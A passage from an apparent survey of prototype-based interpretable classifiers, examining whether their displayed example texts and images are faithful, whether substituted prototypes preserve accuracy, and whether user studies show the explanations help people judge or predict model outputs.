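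Comparing the gap with the distances that decide the label is more useful than asking only whether the gap is zero. By the triangle inequality, an input's distance to the displayed text differs from its distance to the prototype by at most $g_j$. If the input is 0.80 from the prototype and the gap is 0.05, the displayed text is between 0.75 and 0.85 from the input and represents the prototype well. With a gap of 0.60, the displayed text could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.40 away. Koulogeorge and colleagues count any gap above zero as unfaithful, although they take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, who had urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

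Earlier experiments suggest that the displayed text may only roughly match its prototype. Das and colleagues listed the five nearest training texts for each of ProtoTEx's 20 prototypes. The 100 entries included only 17 different texts without normalised distances, and 88 with them. In proto-lm, each training text pulls a set number of prototypes towards itself. When Xie and colleagues raised that number, far fewer prototypes had a text of their own, while accuracy rose slightly. If two different prototypes share a displayed text, it can't match both exactly, and the user can't tell them apart.

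Xie and colleagues tested proto-lm's faithfulness by adapting comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which other researchers apply to highlighted words. They removed between 1% and 50% of the prototypes, starting with the most similar, by setting their class weights to zero. The predicted class's logit generally fell further as they removed more. Removing the least similar prototypes had relatively little effect. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that the test doesn't use the displayed texts, so its results would be the same whatever text was attached to each prototype. The test shows that the model uses its prototypes, which its architecture already ensured.

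Koulogeorge and colleagues also say that no existing measure can quantify faithfulness at the level of whole examples, and they argue from definitions instead. Both problems seem measurable, though. A researcher could count how often the closest prototype differs from the one with the largest effect on the decision. They could also replace each $p_j$ with its $S_i$ and record how much the similarities and the ranking change for each test text. Koulogeorge and colleagues made that replacement as part of their repair, but they report only its effect on accuracy.

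### The repair and its cost

The repair, which they call Faithful Alignment, combines the new ranking and the ban on negative weights with projection after training:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{S_i}\|S_i-p_j\|^2$$

This finds the same training text as the labelling formula, but the text's encoding now overwrites the prototype, so the gap becomes zero.

Changing the prototypes and weights can change predictions, so Koulogeorge and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the repair, using up to five encoders and five tasks. Besides SST5 and HoC, the tasks were SST2 (labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative), QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

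| Model | Average change in accuracy (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | 5.5 (RoBERTa-large on SST5) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | 14.5 (BART-large on RTE) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | 4.1 (BART-large on SST5) |

Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that the repair causes only minor decreases in accuracy. That is reasonable for proto-lm and ProtoPatient, though individual results vary around the averages. More than half of proto-lm's total gain comes from a single result, BERT on HoC, which rose from 84.3% to 94.0%. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

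ProtoTEx's losses are too large to call "minor". The individual results in the paper average −3.1, slightly worse than the average it reports. The losses are concentrated in the two sentence-pair tasks and the three older encoders.

| Encoder for ProtoTEx | QNLI, before → after | RTE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.3% → 82.0% | 66.7% → 53.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3% → 83.5% | 60.0% → 52.7% |
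| BART-large | 93.2% → 88.9% | 77.6% → 63.1% |
| ELECTRA | 92.2% → 92.3% | 73.2% → 72.2% |
| Llama-2-7b | 93.6% → 93.5% | 81.0% → 81.3% |

RTE has two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. BERT's accuracy fell from nearly 17 points above that level to 3 points above it, which makes the repaired classifier almost useless for the task. On QNLI, BERT's error rate nearly doubled. A developer using ELECTRA or Llama-2 would lose little accuracy on these tasks, but Das and colleagues built ProtoTEx on BART and BERT.

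The results don't show which part of the repair caused the losses, because Koulogeorge and colleagues applied all of it at once. The ban on negative weights is an unlikely cause, at least in principle. Since adding a constant to a prototype's weights doesn't change the probabilities, any classifier with negative weights has an equivalent without them, although training may not find it. For proto-lm, the ban may hardly affect the labels. If $T_c$ is the total similarity to the prototypes of class $c$ and $T$ is the total for all classes, ProtoPNet's starting weights give

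$$\text{logit}_c=T_c-0.5\,(T-T_c)=1.5\,T_c-0.5\,T$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the model predicts the class with the largest $T_c$ with or without the negative weights. If the trained weights stay close to those values, setting the negative ones to zero will rarely change the predicted label.

Projection is a likelier cause. Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTEx suffers most because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes. A prototype that mostly supports one class may then be projected onto a training text from another, whereas proto-lm restricts projection to texts of the prototype's own class. If that explanation is right, their results may overstate the harm to ProtoTEx as Das and colleagues designed it, because its full training procedure does separate propaganda prototypes from the neutral one. Koulogeorge and colleagues didn't test the repair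 on propaganda detection, the task ProtoTEx was built for.

Projection can also merge prototypes. If two prototypes have the same nearest text, they become the same vector, and the classifier can no longer use the difference between them. In an experiment on proto-lm that fits this account, Koulogeorge and colleagues projected many prototypes onto a small sample of training texts, and accuracy generally dropped a lot. With few prototypes and few texts, accuracy improved.

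Projection doesn't always make a classifier less accurate on new data. Koulogeorge and colleagues trained classifiers on SST2 and tested them on longer film reviews and on tweets without further training. The repaired versions were more accurate than the originals, by a margin that grew with the number of prototypes.

Adjusting the class weights after projection, as Chen and colleagues do for ProtoPNet, might recover some of ProtoTEx's lost accuracy. Koulogeorge and colleagues do not describe this step. It would take little compute, because only the final layer needs training. If the encoder were also retrained, the displayed text's encoding would change while the stored prototype stayed the same, so the two would no longer match.

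### How far projection goes

Text classifiers did not inherit the faithfulness gap from ProtoPNet, which had projection from the start. Chen and colleagues had raised much the same objection to other image models. They wrote that a researcher could find the image patches that most strongly activate part of such a model and call them prototypes, but that these explanations aren't always faithful because the patches take no part in the model's computation. The objection applies to ProtoTEx and proto-lm, but not to ProSeNet or the sentence version of Proto-Trex, because those two kept projection.

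Projection works better for whole sentences than for image patches, because a projected whole-sentence prototype is the encoding of an entire text, which the software can display without cropping. With image patches, ProtoPNet's software can draw a box around the wrong pixels even after the prototype has been projected.

How much accuracy a classifier loses to projection depends partly on the gap, which is the distance that projection moves the prototype. The theorem by Chen and colleagues about which predictions survive projection assumes ProtoPNet's own similarity formula, but more generally, moving a prototype a short distance should change few predictions. A larger gap means that the displayed text was a worse stand-in for the prototype and that projection is more likely to reduce accuracy. ProtoPatient fits this pattern. Koulogeorge and colleagues found that it had a smaller gap than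 the other two models and lost no accuracy on average. They suggest that this is because its prototypes start as averages of real encodings and its training objective has no terms for clustering or separation. So if projection ruins a classifier, the labels on its prototypes were poor, and a developer who kept those labels to preserve accuracy would be keeping explanations that don't describe the model.

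Even with a gap of zero, projection shows the user only which text the model compared with the input, not why the encoder placed the input near it. ProSeNet's training includes projection, yet a ProSeNet model matched the complaint about an $800 car repair with praise for a 24-hour shop. Knowing that the praise really was the reference point doesn't help the customer understand the match. Both Xie and colleagues and Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations remain limited by how well people can interpret the underlying language model. Projection also can't show whether the classifier needed these particular texts. Prototype substitution tests that.

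Projection helps even less with a surrogate, such as the one that Wei and colleagues train to match a large language model. It would make the displayed texts the prototypes that the surrogate uses, but the large language model does not use those prototypes. The texts could therefore be faithful to the surrogate and still misrepresent the model that the user wants to understand.

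## Whether the choice of prototypes matters to the decision

A classifier may compare its inputs with the displayed text without depending on that particular text. If thousands of other texts would have worked equally well, a reader who looks to the displayed text for the reason behind a label may be studying an arbitrary choice. Prototype substitution tests whether the choice matters by replacing a trained model's prototypes with encodings of unrelated data and measuring the remaining accuracy.

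### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

The experiment in *Birds look like cars* used ProtoViT, a part-prototype model with a vision transformer as its encoder. Each prototype combines up to four small patches, and its similarity to an input is the sum of those patches' cosines with the matching input patches, so it is at most 4. The researchers trained the model on the usual 200 bird species. They then encoded car photographs, found the car patches most similar to each bird prototype, and overwrote the prototype with the encoding of those patches. This changes the similarities, so they fine-tuned the model for ten more passes through the data. They describe the correction as refitting the final layer.

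They repeated the experiment with photographs of 13 bird species that weren't in the training data. The table shows accuracy on the original 200 species.

| Encoder | Own bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. When the classifier was given car prototypes, its accuracy fell by 1.5 and 2.5 points with the first two encoders and by 6.7 points with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest. With the first two, car prototypes worked about as well as prototypes of unfamiliar birds.

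The substitutes were far from random, though. In a simpler version, the researchers assigned the car photographs to bird species at random and, during training, projected each prototype onto a patch from the cars assigned to its species. Accuracy was then 68.6% to 77.1%, on average 9 points lower than with the more careful method. One likely reason is that each prototype had far fewer candidate patches, so the nearest was a worse match. Accuracy also fell as the researchers replaced a larger share of the prototypes.

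Many of the substitutes share a visible feature with the bird parts. One prototype that had matched black wings now matches black car doors, and another pairs orange plumage with orange paintwork. To explain why a photograph shows a least auklet, the altered model matches the bird's eye with a headlight, at a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

The same paper shows that someone who controls the training of a part-prototype model can plant a hidden trigger that changes the label while the explanation conceals the reason.

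### Does surviving accuracy discredit the prototypes?

The researchers conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They argue that prototypes explain how a model recognises birds only if they show features by which birds can be recognised. Prototypes that show cars lack those features, yet the model still recognises the birds. Its correct decisions therefore can't depend on what the prototypes depict, and a user who accepts the original explanations because they show sensible bird parts is relying on something the model doesn't need.

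One objection is that the original model still computes with its own prototypes. The classifier with car prototypes has different reference points and class weights, so its success doesn't change how the original model reached its decisions. Suppose a navigator works out a ship's position from its distances to three lighthouses. Three other lighthouses would have given the same position, but an accurate account of her calculation has to name the three she used.

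The objection is correct about faithfulness, but it is less help to someone who wants to learn from what the prototypes look like. If the classifier uses prototypes only as fixed points to measure from, then only their locations enter the calculation. An explanation can then name the right prototypes, and the user can still be wrong to look for features they share with the input.

The substitution experiment therefore strongly supports the conclusion that high accuracy is no evidence of meaningful prototypes. A developer can't defend the displayed examples by citing the classifier's 87% accuracy. But the experiment doesn't show that the original prototypes were meaningless. The car patches that worked were the ones closest to the bird prototypes, and many matched them in colour. The model may have compared colours, in which case "black wing" was a fair description of a prototype, but more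 specific than the model required.

### Why distances to unrelated points can be enough

Elementary algebra shows how a classifier can use unrelated reference points without losing anything. Suppose a whole-sentence classifier multiplies squared distances to those points by class weights, as ProtoTEx does, and then adds a constant. The weights may be positive or negative.

To keep the first example small, suppose that the encoder turns each review into a single number $x$, which is near 0 for harsh reviews and near 1 for favourable ones. The classifier should answer "positive" when $x$ is above 0.5. With two reviews as prototypes, one at 0 and one at 1, it can use the score

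$$x^2-(x-1)^2=2x-1$$

which is above zero exactly when $x$ is above 0.5. Now replace the reviews with two weather reports, whose encodings happen to be 5 and 7. After refitting the weights and the constant, the score is

$$\tfrac12(x-5)^2-\tfrac12(x-7)^2+11=2x-1$$

The two classifiers give every review the same score, but one explains its decisions with reviews and the other with weather reports.

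The same thing happens with longer vectors. Let $e$ be the input's vector, with $d$ numbers in it, and let $p_1,\dots,p_m$ be the prototypes. For a task with two labels, let $w_j$ be the difference between prototype $j$'s weights for the two classes, since only that difference affects the probabilities. The score is

$$\sum_j w_j\|e-p_j\|^2+b=\Bigl(\sum_j w_j\Bigr)\|e\|^2-2\Bigl(\sum_j w_jp_j\Bigr)\cdot e+\sum_j w_j\|p_j\|^2+b$$

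If the weights add up to zero, the quadratic term $\|e\|^2$ disappears. What remains is a linear classifier, which measures how far $e$ lies along one direction and adds a constant. The direction is $-2\sum_j w_jp_j$. With weights that add up to zero, this also equals

$$-2\sum_j w_j(p_j-p_1)$$

so the classifier can use any direction that it can build from the differences between prototypes. If the prototypes affinely span the space, meaning that no flat subspace of lower dimension contains them all, those differences can produce every direction. This takes at least $d+1$ prototypes. The constant $b$ then puts the boundary between the labels in the right place. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each logit.

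Any $d+1$ points that span the space can therefore express any linear classifier on the encoder's vectors. Under these conditions, the content of the prototypes does not affect which labels the classifier can learn to give. The encoder and the class weights hold all the information about the task.

Leaving out the constant, as ProtoTEx does, makes little difference. One more prototype can replace it, because the extra weight can set the boundary, provided the prototypes still span the space and don't all lie on one sphere. Das and colleagues found in early experiments that, with normalised distances, including the constant made no difference.

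### Fewer prototypes, positive weights and a trained encoder

Text classifiers rarely have enough prototypes for the full argument to apply. A vector from BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, contains 768 numbers, so spanning the space takes 769 prototypes. Twenty prototypes, as in ProtoTEx, have at most 19 independent differences. If those differences were random directions, they would capture on average 19/768, or 2.5%, of the squared length of the direction the task needs, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.16. Twenty arbitrary points would then be poor reference points, and the choice of prototypes would matter a great deal.

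Unlike arbitrary points, real text vectors vary much more along some directions than along others. A task with $C$ classes needs only $C-1$ directions, so a task with two labels needs only one. Twenty recipes might well differ along the direction that separates good reviews from bad ones, for example because some are enthusiastic and others dry. Only an experiment can show whether they differ enough.

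Restrictions on the weights can make the choice of prototypes matter more. A ban on negative weights does nothing by itself, as explained earlier, but the situation changes if each prototype may support only its own class. Suppose that the similarity is minus the squared distance and that the weights of each class add up to the same total $W$. If $\bar p_c$ is the weighted average of the prototypes of class $c$, and $\bar p_r$ that of a rival class, the difference between the two logits is

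$$2W(\bar p_c-\bar p_r)\cdot e+\text{constant}$$

To separate a class from its rival, the classifier can now use only directions that lead from the rival's prototypes to the class's own. In the example with the weather reports, suppose that the report at 5 belongs to "positive" and the one at 7 to "negative". The classifier then gives harsh reviews a higher "positive" score than favourable ones, and adding a constant cannot correct this. Unequal totals would bring back the quadratic term, which could allow some correction, but unrelated texts would still not be guaranteed to work as prototypes. It would therefore be more surprising if accuracy survived substitution in a model like the repaired proto-lm, where a prototype counts only for its own class, than in ProtoTEx.

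The encoder's effect depends on when it is trained. Training before the substitution draws texts with the same label together, so a few directions carry most of the information about the label and a few reference points can capture it. This would help explain how TesNet, in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, reached about 88% accuracy on seven classes of animals with only seven prototypes, which hardly resembled the regions they matched. Seven points have six independent differences, the number of directions that seven classes need, though this count is only suggestive because TesNet doesn't use plain squared distances. TesNet's encoder had also been pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs, so it probably separated the classes well from the start.

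Training after the substitution is a more serious complication. If the encoder can still change, any two different points can then serve as prototypes for two labels, even with fixed positive weights, because training can move favourable reviews towards the point that originally encoded one weather report and harsh reviews towards the point that encoded the other. A substitution test that lets the encoder adapt would almost certainly succeed, so its success would reveal very little about the original prototypes.

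Most real models also depart from the formula. ProtoTEx normalises the distances before weighting them. A classifier that uses cosine similarity is linear in the direction of the text's vector even if its weights don't add up to zero, because cosine similarity has no quadratic term to cancel. ProtoViT uses cosine similarity, but it picks the best-matching patches separately for each prototype, which makes its scores nonlinear. The algebra therefore may explain why the car prototypes worked, but it doesn't prove that they had to.

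ProSeNet's similarity, $\exp(-d^2)$ with $d$ as the distance, makes substitution harder. The squared distance between a review at 0.8 and the weather report at 5 is 17.64, so their similarity is about 0.00000002. The final layer would need enormous weights to make use of so small a number. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score also flattens at large distances, but more gradually. In such models, a substitute is useful only if it lies fairly close to the inputs, which may be why finding the nearest car patch is a good strategy.

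### How close text experiments have come

No published study appears to have tested a text prototype classifier with prototypes from an unrelated domain. Ming and Qu's edits to ProSeNet were a mild version of this test, but their replacement prototypes were also reviews, and the model could adapt to them during retraining.

In a closer experiment, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025, *HatePrototypes*) moved prototypes between datasets that share the task of labelling social media posts as hateful or not. Two of the four datasets consist mainly of explicit abuse (OLID and HateXplain), and two of implicit hate such as coded language and stereotypes (IHC and SBIC). They fine-tuned BERT-base and OPT-125M, a generative language model of similar size, on one dataset at a time. Each classifier had two prototypes, the average encodings of hateful and of harmless training posts. It gave a new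 post the label of the prototype with the higher cosine similarity.

This design has no class weights, so nothing could be refitted when the prototypes changed. In that respect the test is stricter than the one on birds. Proskurina and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model and its test posts, built the two averages from another dataset, and measured how much of the original macro-F1 remained. (Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.)

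Proskurina and colleagues describe the prototypes as interchangeable between datasets. Models fine-tuned on OLID kept between 95% and 100% of their score with prototypes from the other datasets. For the two implicit datasets, BERT kept 96.7% of its score, but OPT kept only 64.0%. For the two explicit datasets, BERT kept 90.1% and OPT 72.4%.

That description is too generous for OPT. With its own prototypes, OPT scored 75.9 on IHC and 81.2 on SBIC. With borrowed prototypes it kept 64% of those scores, which leaves between 49 and 52, and labelling posts by coin toss would score a little under 50. So the borrowed prototypes made OPT almost useless on that pair, even though they came from the same task. The description is fair for BERT, which still scored somewhere between 71 and 80.

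These results show that BERT places hateful posts in roughly the same direction from harmless ones, whichever dataset the posts come from. That is reassuring if prototypes are meant to represent hatefulness in general, but it has little bearing on whether recipes could replace them. If anything, OPT's result is evidence that prototypes aren't arbitrary, at least when the classifier can't refit any weights to suit them.

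Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Proskurina and colleagues took models fine-tuned on one dataset and tested them on another, using either the model's ordinary final layer or prototypes built from the new dataset. For BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain and tested on SBIC, replacing the final layer with SBIC prototypes raised the macro-F1 by 28 points, to 71.4. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the prototypes.

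The number of texts averaged into a prototype also matters. For some pairs of datasets, the researchers drew 100 random samples of training posts at each sample size. Averages of 50 posts per class worked nearly as well as averages of 500, but with 5 posts per class the score on two of the pairs was about 55% instead of 70% to 75%. An average of many posts therefore hardly depends on which posts a developer picks. If a prototype encodes a single text, as projection requires, the choice of that text could matter much more.

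A proper substitution test on text would be cheap. A researcher could train a classifier of film reviews, freeze the encoder, and overwrite the prototypes with encodings of recipes. The results would need several comparisons to be informative:

- Recipes chosen for their closeness to the original prototypes, and recipes chosen at random, would show how much of the accuracy depends on finding a good match.
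- Accuracy before and after refitting the class weights would show how much the final layer compensates.
- Random vectors in place of recipes would show whether the substitutes have to be texts at all.
- A linear classifier on the same frozen encoder would show how much of the label the vectors contain without any prototypes.

The algebra suggests that refitting the weights would recover most of the accuracy when the encoder is fine-tuned and there are two labels. It does not support that prediction for a classifier with few prototypes, an encoder that was not fine-tuned, and weights that count only for one class.

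### Prototypes that duplicate each other

Prototypes can also become interchangeable without any tampering, if a classifier learns several that play the same role. This seems to have happened in ProtoTEx, whose prototypes shared neighbours, as described earlier. Normalising the distances raised the number of different neighbouring texts from 17 to 88, out of a possible 100, and nearly all of the 88 were neighbours of only one prototype. Macro-F1 also rose from 0.69 to 0.75, the same as BART without prototypes.

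Duplicate prototypes make the class weights ambiguous. Suppose two identical prototypes each have a similarity of 0.8 to the input. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 contribute 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. Weights of 3 and −2 contribute 2.4 and −1.6, which also add up to 0.8. Both sets of weights give the same label for every input, but in the second, one text appears as strong evidence for the class and an identical text as strong evidence against it. *Birds look like cars* reports a similar case in the classifier with car prototypes, where two closely related prototypes had contradictory weights for the same species.

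However, two prototypes can share neighbours without being the same. In the example with the weather reports, prototypes at 5 and 7 have the same nearest review, the most favourable one at 1, yet together they classify every review correctly. If projection moved both to 1, they would become identical, and the classifier could no longer tell any two reviews apart. Prototypes outside the region where texts are found could therefore share displayed examples and still all be necessary. Neighbour counts can't distinguish such prototypes from true duplicates. The distances between the prototypes would, but Das and colleagues don't report them.

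Some evidence suggests that ProtoTEx's normalised prototypes specialise. The dataset divides propaganda into 18 techniques, and sentences that use a given technique tend to be closest to particular prototypes. But the classifier only has to detect whether a sentence contains propaganda. Sentences without propaganda were closest only to the single prototype for that class, and sentences with propaganda were closest only to the others. So a switch from one propaganda prototype to another would often change the displayed example without changing the label.

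### Removing prototypes instead of replacing them

Substitution tests whether a classifier could have worked with other prototypes. Ablation, or removing a component and measuring the damage, tests whether the trained classifier depends on the prototypes it has. The results can differ because a classifier may fail when it loses a prototype but recover completely when given a replacement.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* reports how often bird classifiers made the same decision when only the prototypes that an image activated most strongly were kept. With the top 10, most of ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same. ProtoPool, which shares its 202 prototypes between species, kept only 12% of its decisions with the top 10 and 39% with the top 100. An explanation that lists ten of ProtoPool's prototypes therefore leaves out most of what determined the label, even if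 the ten are well chosen. For text, Das and colleagues gave participants in their user studies the texts of five of ProtoTEx's 20 prototypes, but they don't report how many labels would stay the same if only those five were kept.

A recent generative model allows a more direct test. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present PRISM, which predicts the next token of a text. A transformer first produces a vector $z$ for the current position. PRISM compares it with a bank of prototypes and keeps the few most similar ones, each with a non-negative activation $a_i$. The weighted sum of those prototypes reproduces most of $z$, and a residual $r$ makes up the difference:

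$$z=\sum_i a_ip_i+r$$

A final matrix then converts both parts into scores for every possible token, so each prototype has a separate contribution to the prediction.

Substitution would be useless as a test of this model. The residual is defined as whatever part of $z$ the prototypes do not reproduce, so the prototype part and the residual always add up to $z$. Replacing every prototype with an arbitrary vector would not change any prediction, provided the model recalculated the residual.

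Ley and colleagues instead removed one part at a time and measured the increase in the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct token. They tested versions trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The control version was trained without the clustering terms in the normal training objective, which pull prototypes and token vectors towards each other.

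| Version | Loss of the intact model | Increase without residual | Increase without prototypes | Average similarity of a prototype to its nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clustering | 1.25 | 0.64 | 8.08 | 0.99 |
| Without clustering | 1.24 | 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.18 |

In the version with clustering, removing the residual roughly halves the probability of the correct token, while removing the prototypes divides it by about 3,200 (both as geometric averages). So the predictions depend on the prototypes, but they depend on them just as much in the control version, where the prototypes lie far from any actual token. The training objective keeps the residual small in both versions, so the prototypes make up the larger part of $z$, and removing them is bound to lower the probability more. Ablation therefore shows that the model uses its prototypes, but it does not show whether they represent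 anything a reader could recognise.

The versions with and without clustering have almost the same loss. Ley and colleagues conclude that if many sets of prototypes predict equally well, a developer can choose a meaningful set with hardly any increase in loss. In a sentence about baking a cake for a friend's birthday, the most influential prototype favours words like "tiger", "gorilla" and "dancer" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. If a classifier stays accurate when its prototypes are substituted, accuracy doesn't select for meaningful prototypes, so developers have a reason to add a training term or a human check that does.

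Removing prototypes one at a time could also show whether each does what its displayed text suggests. Ley and colleagues report that suppressing selected prototypes removes particular behaviours without further training or a measurable loss of quality. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly targeted edits in a language model that uses prototypes in every layer to route information between tokens. In a text classifier, a researcher could delete a prototype whose displayed example complains about slow service, then check whether scores change mainly for other complaints about slow service. If scores changed just as much for complaints about food and prices, the prototype would represent negative reviews in general, and any other negative review could have taken its place.

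## Whether the explanations help people judge and predict the model

An explanation can name exactly the prototypes a classifier used and still not help its reader. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people do three things: spot the model's errors, by accepting its right predictions and rejecting its wrong ones; make better decisions than they would without the model; and predict the model's output for a given input. Simulatability is how well a person can make this last prediction from the explanation.

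A reader can get one of these benefits without the others. If an explanation lists ten training texts with their labels, and eight are labeled "positive", she can predict that the model will answer "positive" without reading any of the texts, but she learns nothing about whether that answer is right. A doctor may see at once that a model's diagnosis is wrong without knowing how the model reached it. Evidence of one benefit is therefore weak evidence for the others.

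### Accepting wrong predictions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Prototype explanations encourage it because users see a prediction alongside training examples chosen for their closeness to the input, and they can nearly always find something the input and the examples share. If the bias is strong, users will accept wrong predictions about as readily as right ones.

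Kim and colleagues, whose similarity ratings were discussed earlier, used two tasks to test whether explanations help people judge a model's predictions. In the "agreement task", participants saw a photograph, one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the main test, the "distinction task", they saw the explanations for four possible classes side by side and picked the class they thought was correct. Neither task showed the names of the bird species, so participants had to rely on the explanations. For comparison, the researchers included GradCAM and BagNet, which highlight the areas of a photograph that count towards a class and don't use prototypes.

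| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

(The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.)

ProtoPNet's explanations did help people tell right predictions from wrong ones: people accepted the right ones about 20 percentage points more often. If people responded this way to 1,000 predictions from a classifier that is right 80% of the time, they would accept 586 of the 800 right predictions and 107 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the predictions they accepted, 85% would be right, but so would 70% of those they rejected. A user who overruled the model whenever she found its explanation unconvincing would therefore mostly be overruling correct answers.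 With ProtoTree, people accepted right and wrong predictions at almost the same rate.

Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their data fit that account but can't establish it, because no participants judged predictions without explanations, which would have been impossible with the species names hidden. Some of the acceptance may come from a general willingness to trust a computer. With only 50 participants per study, ProtoPNet's 53.6% is also within one standard error of the 50% expected from random guessing. ProtoTree's 62.8% and GradCAM's 67.2% are clearer signs that participants leaned towards acceptance.

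The participants valued the explanations even though these hadn't let them catch errors reliably. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. They first rated their understanding of the methods as fair to good, then lowered their ratings slightly after learning their scores.

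### Comparing four explanations

The distinction task makes confirmation bias less likely because participants have to compare four explanations instead of looking for support for one. Participants shown ProtoPNet's explanations picked the correct class slightly more than half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

ProtoTree's 33.8% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Its full explanations can involve ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants judged only the last two. At each step they decided whether a certain prototype was present in the photograph, and their two answers determined the class. If they were equally good at both steps and their errors were independent, they judged each step correctly about 58% of the time, since $0.58^2\approx0.34$. In a separate check of whether they understood how a decision tree works, 86.5%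 of their answers were correct, so the difficulty was in deciding whether the photograph contained what the prototype showed, which is another example of the similarity gap.

For the two prototype models, the task doesn't show whether people can spot errors, because Kim and colleagues used only photographs that these models had classified correctly. The correct class was always the predicted class, so a participant could identify both by picking the most convincing set of matches. For GradCAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues also used misclassified photographs. On those, people picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

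We have reason to expect a similar drop for ProtoPNet. When it misclassifies a bird, the wrong species has the largest weighted sum of similarities. If the explanation presents that evidence accurately and the participant weighs it as the model did, she will choose the wrong species too. To catch the error, she has to disagree with the model about some of the matches, for example by noticing that a wing it scored highly has the wrong markings. People who don't know birds will find this hard.

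### When the explanation gives away the class

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* also objects to parts of Kim and colleagues' study design other than the rating scales and rectangles. They tested only two part-prototype models, on one dataset. They used the species label to judge prototypes, without evidence that participants knew the fine distinctions between 200 kinds of birds. They also grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, so participants had different information than the model did.

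The objection about scores is fair, because a participant who sees ten matches without scores or class weights can't work out which species has the largest total. Kim and colleagues left these out because pilot studies had shown that the full explanation was too complicated, so they tested a simplified version of ProtoPNet's explanation. The objection about birds is weaker. They deliberately chose an unfamiliar subject, because someone who could name the species would not need the explanation.

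In the paper's own test, participants guessed which class the model had chosen for each image. They saw the ten prototypes that the image activated most, the matching regions, and a confidence level for each match relative to the best one. Each prototype was also labeled with its class, identified by a number instead of a name. The researchers used only images for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, and participants judged 607 explanations in all.

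| Model | Outputs that people predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

The class numbers probably explain most of the gap between 96% here and 54.5% in the distinction task. Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, so if seven of the ten carry the number 38, a participant can answer "38" without looking at the pictures. Counting works less well for ProtoPool, whose prototypes serve several classes and so carried three numbers each, and people predicted fewer than half of its outputs. The test therefore shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation, in which the model adds up evidence for each class, but not that the pictures helped them.

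### Using a prototype and liking it

Recent image studies mostly ask people what they think of the explanations. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, participants judged whether a prototype and a test recording were a "convincing match". *Tell me why* (2025) checked how consistently people would group the images behind each prototype, and notes that testing a model for use in clinics would need a more complex study, with protocols like the one by Kim and colleagues. In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated similarity and also chose which of two explanations fitted an image better, one built from the classes that the model activated most strongly or one built from random classes.

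Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DISPARQ*, asked 120 people both to rate prototypes and to use them. Their model, DisParQ, learns prototypes for parts of objects without using class labels and assigns each image patch to exactly one prototype. Participants saw several image patches that illustrated a prototype, then a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that the prototype corresponded to or "None of the above". The right answer was the region where the model had located the prototype. Participants chose it 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net, an earlier prototype model, and just over half the time for CFM, which describes image regions with concepts from a text vocabulary. Guessing would have been right at most 25% of the time.

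Ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion on both datasets about which prototypes people could use. On birds, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but they located them about equally well (65.0% and 63.6%). On PartImageNet, a more varied set of objects, they rated the prototypes of all three models about equally low, but they located DisParQ's 69.3% of the time and PIP-Net's only 53.2%.

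Asking people to locate a prototype tests a kind of simulatability, since they have to predict one step of the model's computation. This is a stricter test than asking them to read class numbers off an explanation, because they can find the right region only by using the pictures. But Pardyl and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the class or notice an error.

### Recognising propaganda with a model's help

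For text, Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx helps non-experts recognise propaganda. They chose 20 news sentences, half of which contained propaganda, and the model had classified half of each kind correctly. Participants read definitions and examples of four propaganda techniques, then rated how likely each sentence was to contain propaganda. The researchers told them in advance that the model was wrong half the time, to prevent them from trusting it too much. They collected 540 responses across this study and a second one on predicting the model.

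Without help, people were right 59% of the time, but only 44% of the time when they also saw five randomly chosen training sentences. Other participants saw the training sentences that represented the five prototypes that most influenced the model's decision, with or without the model's prediction.

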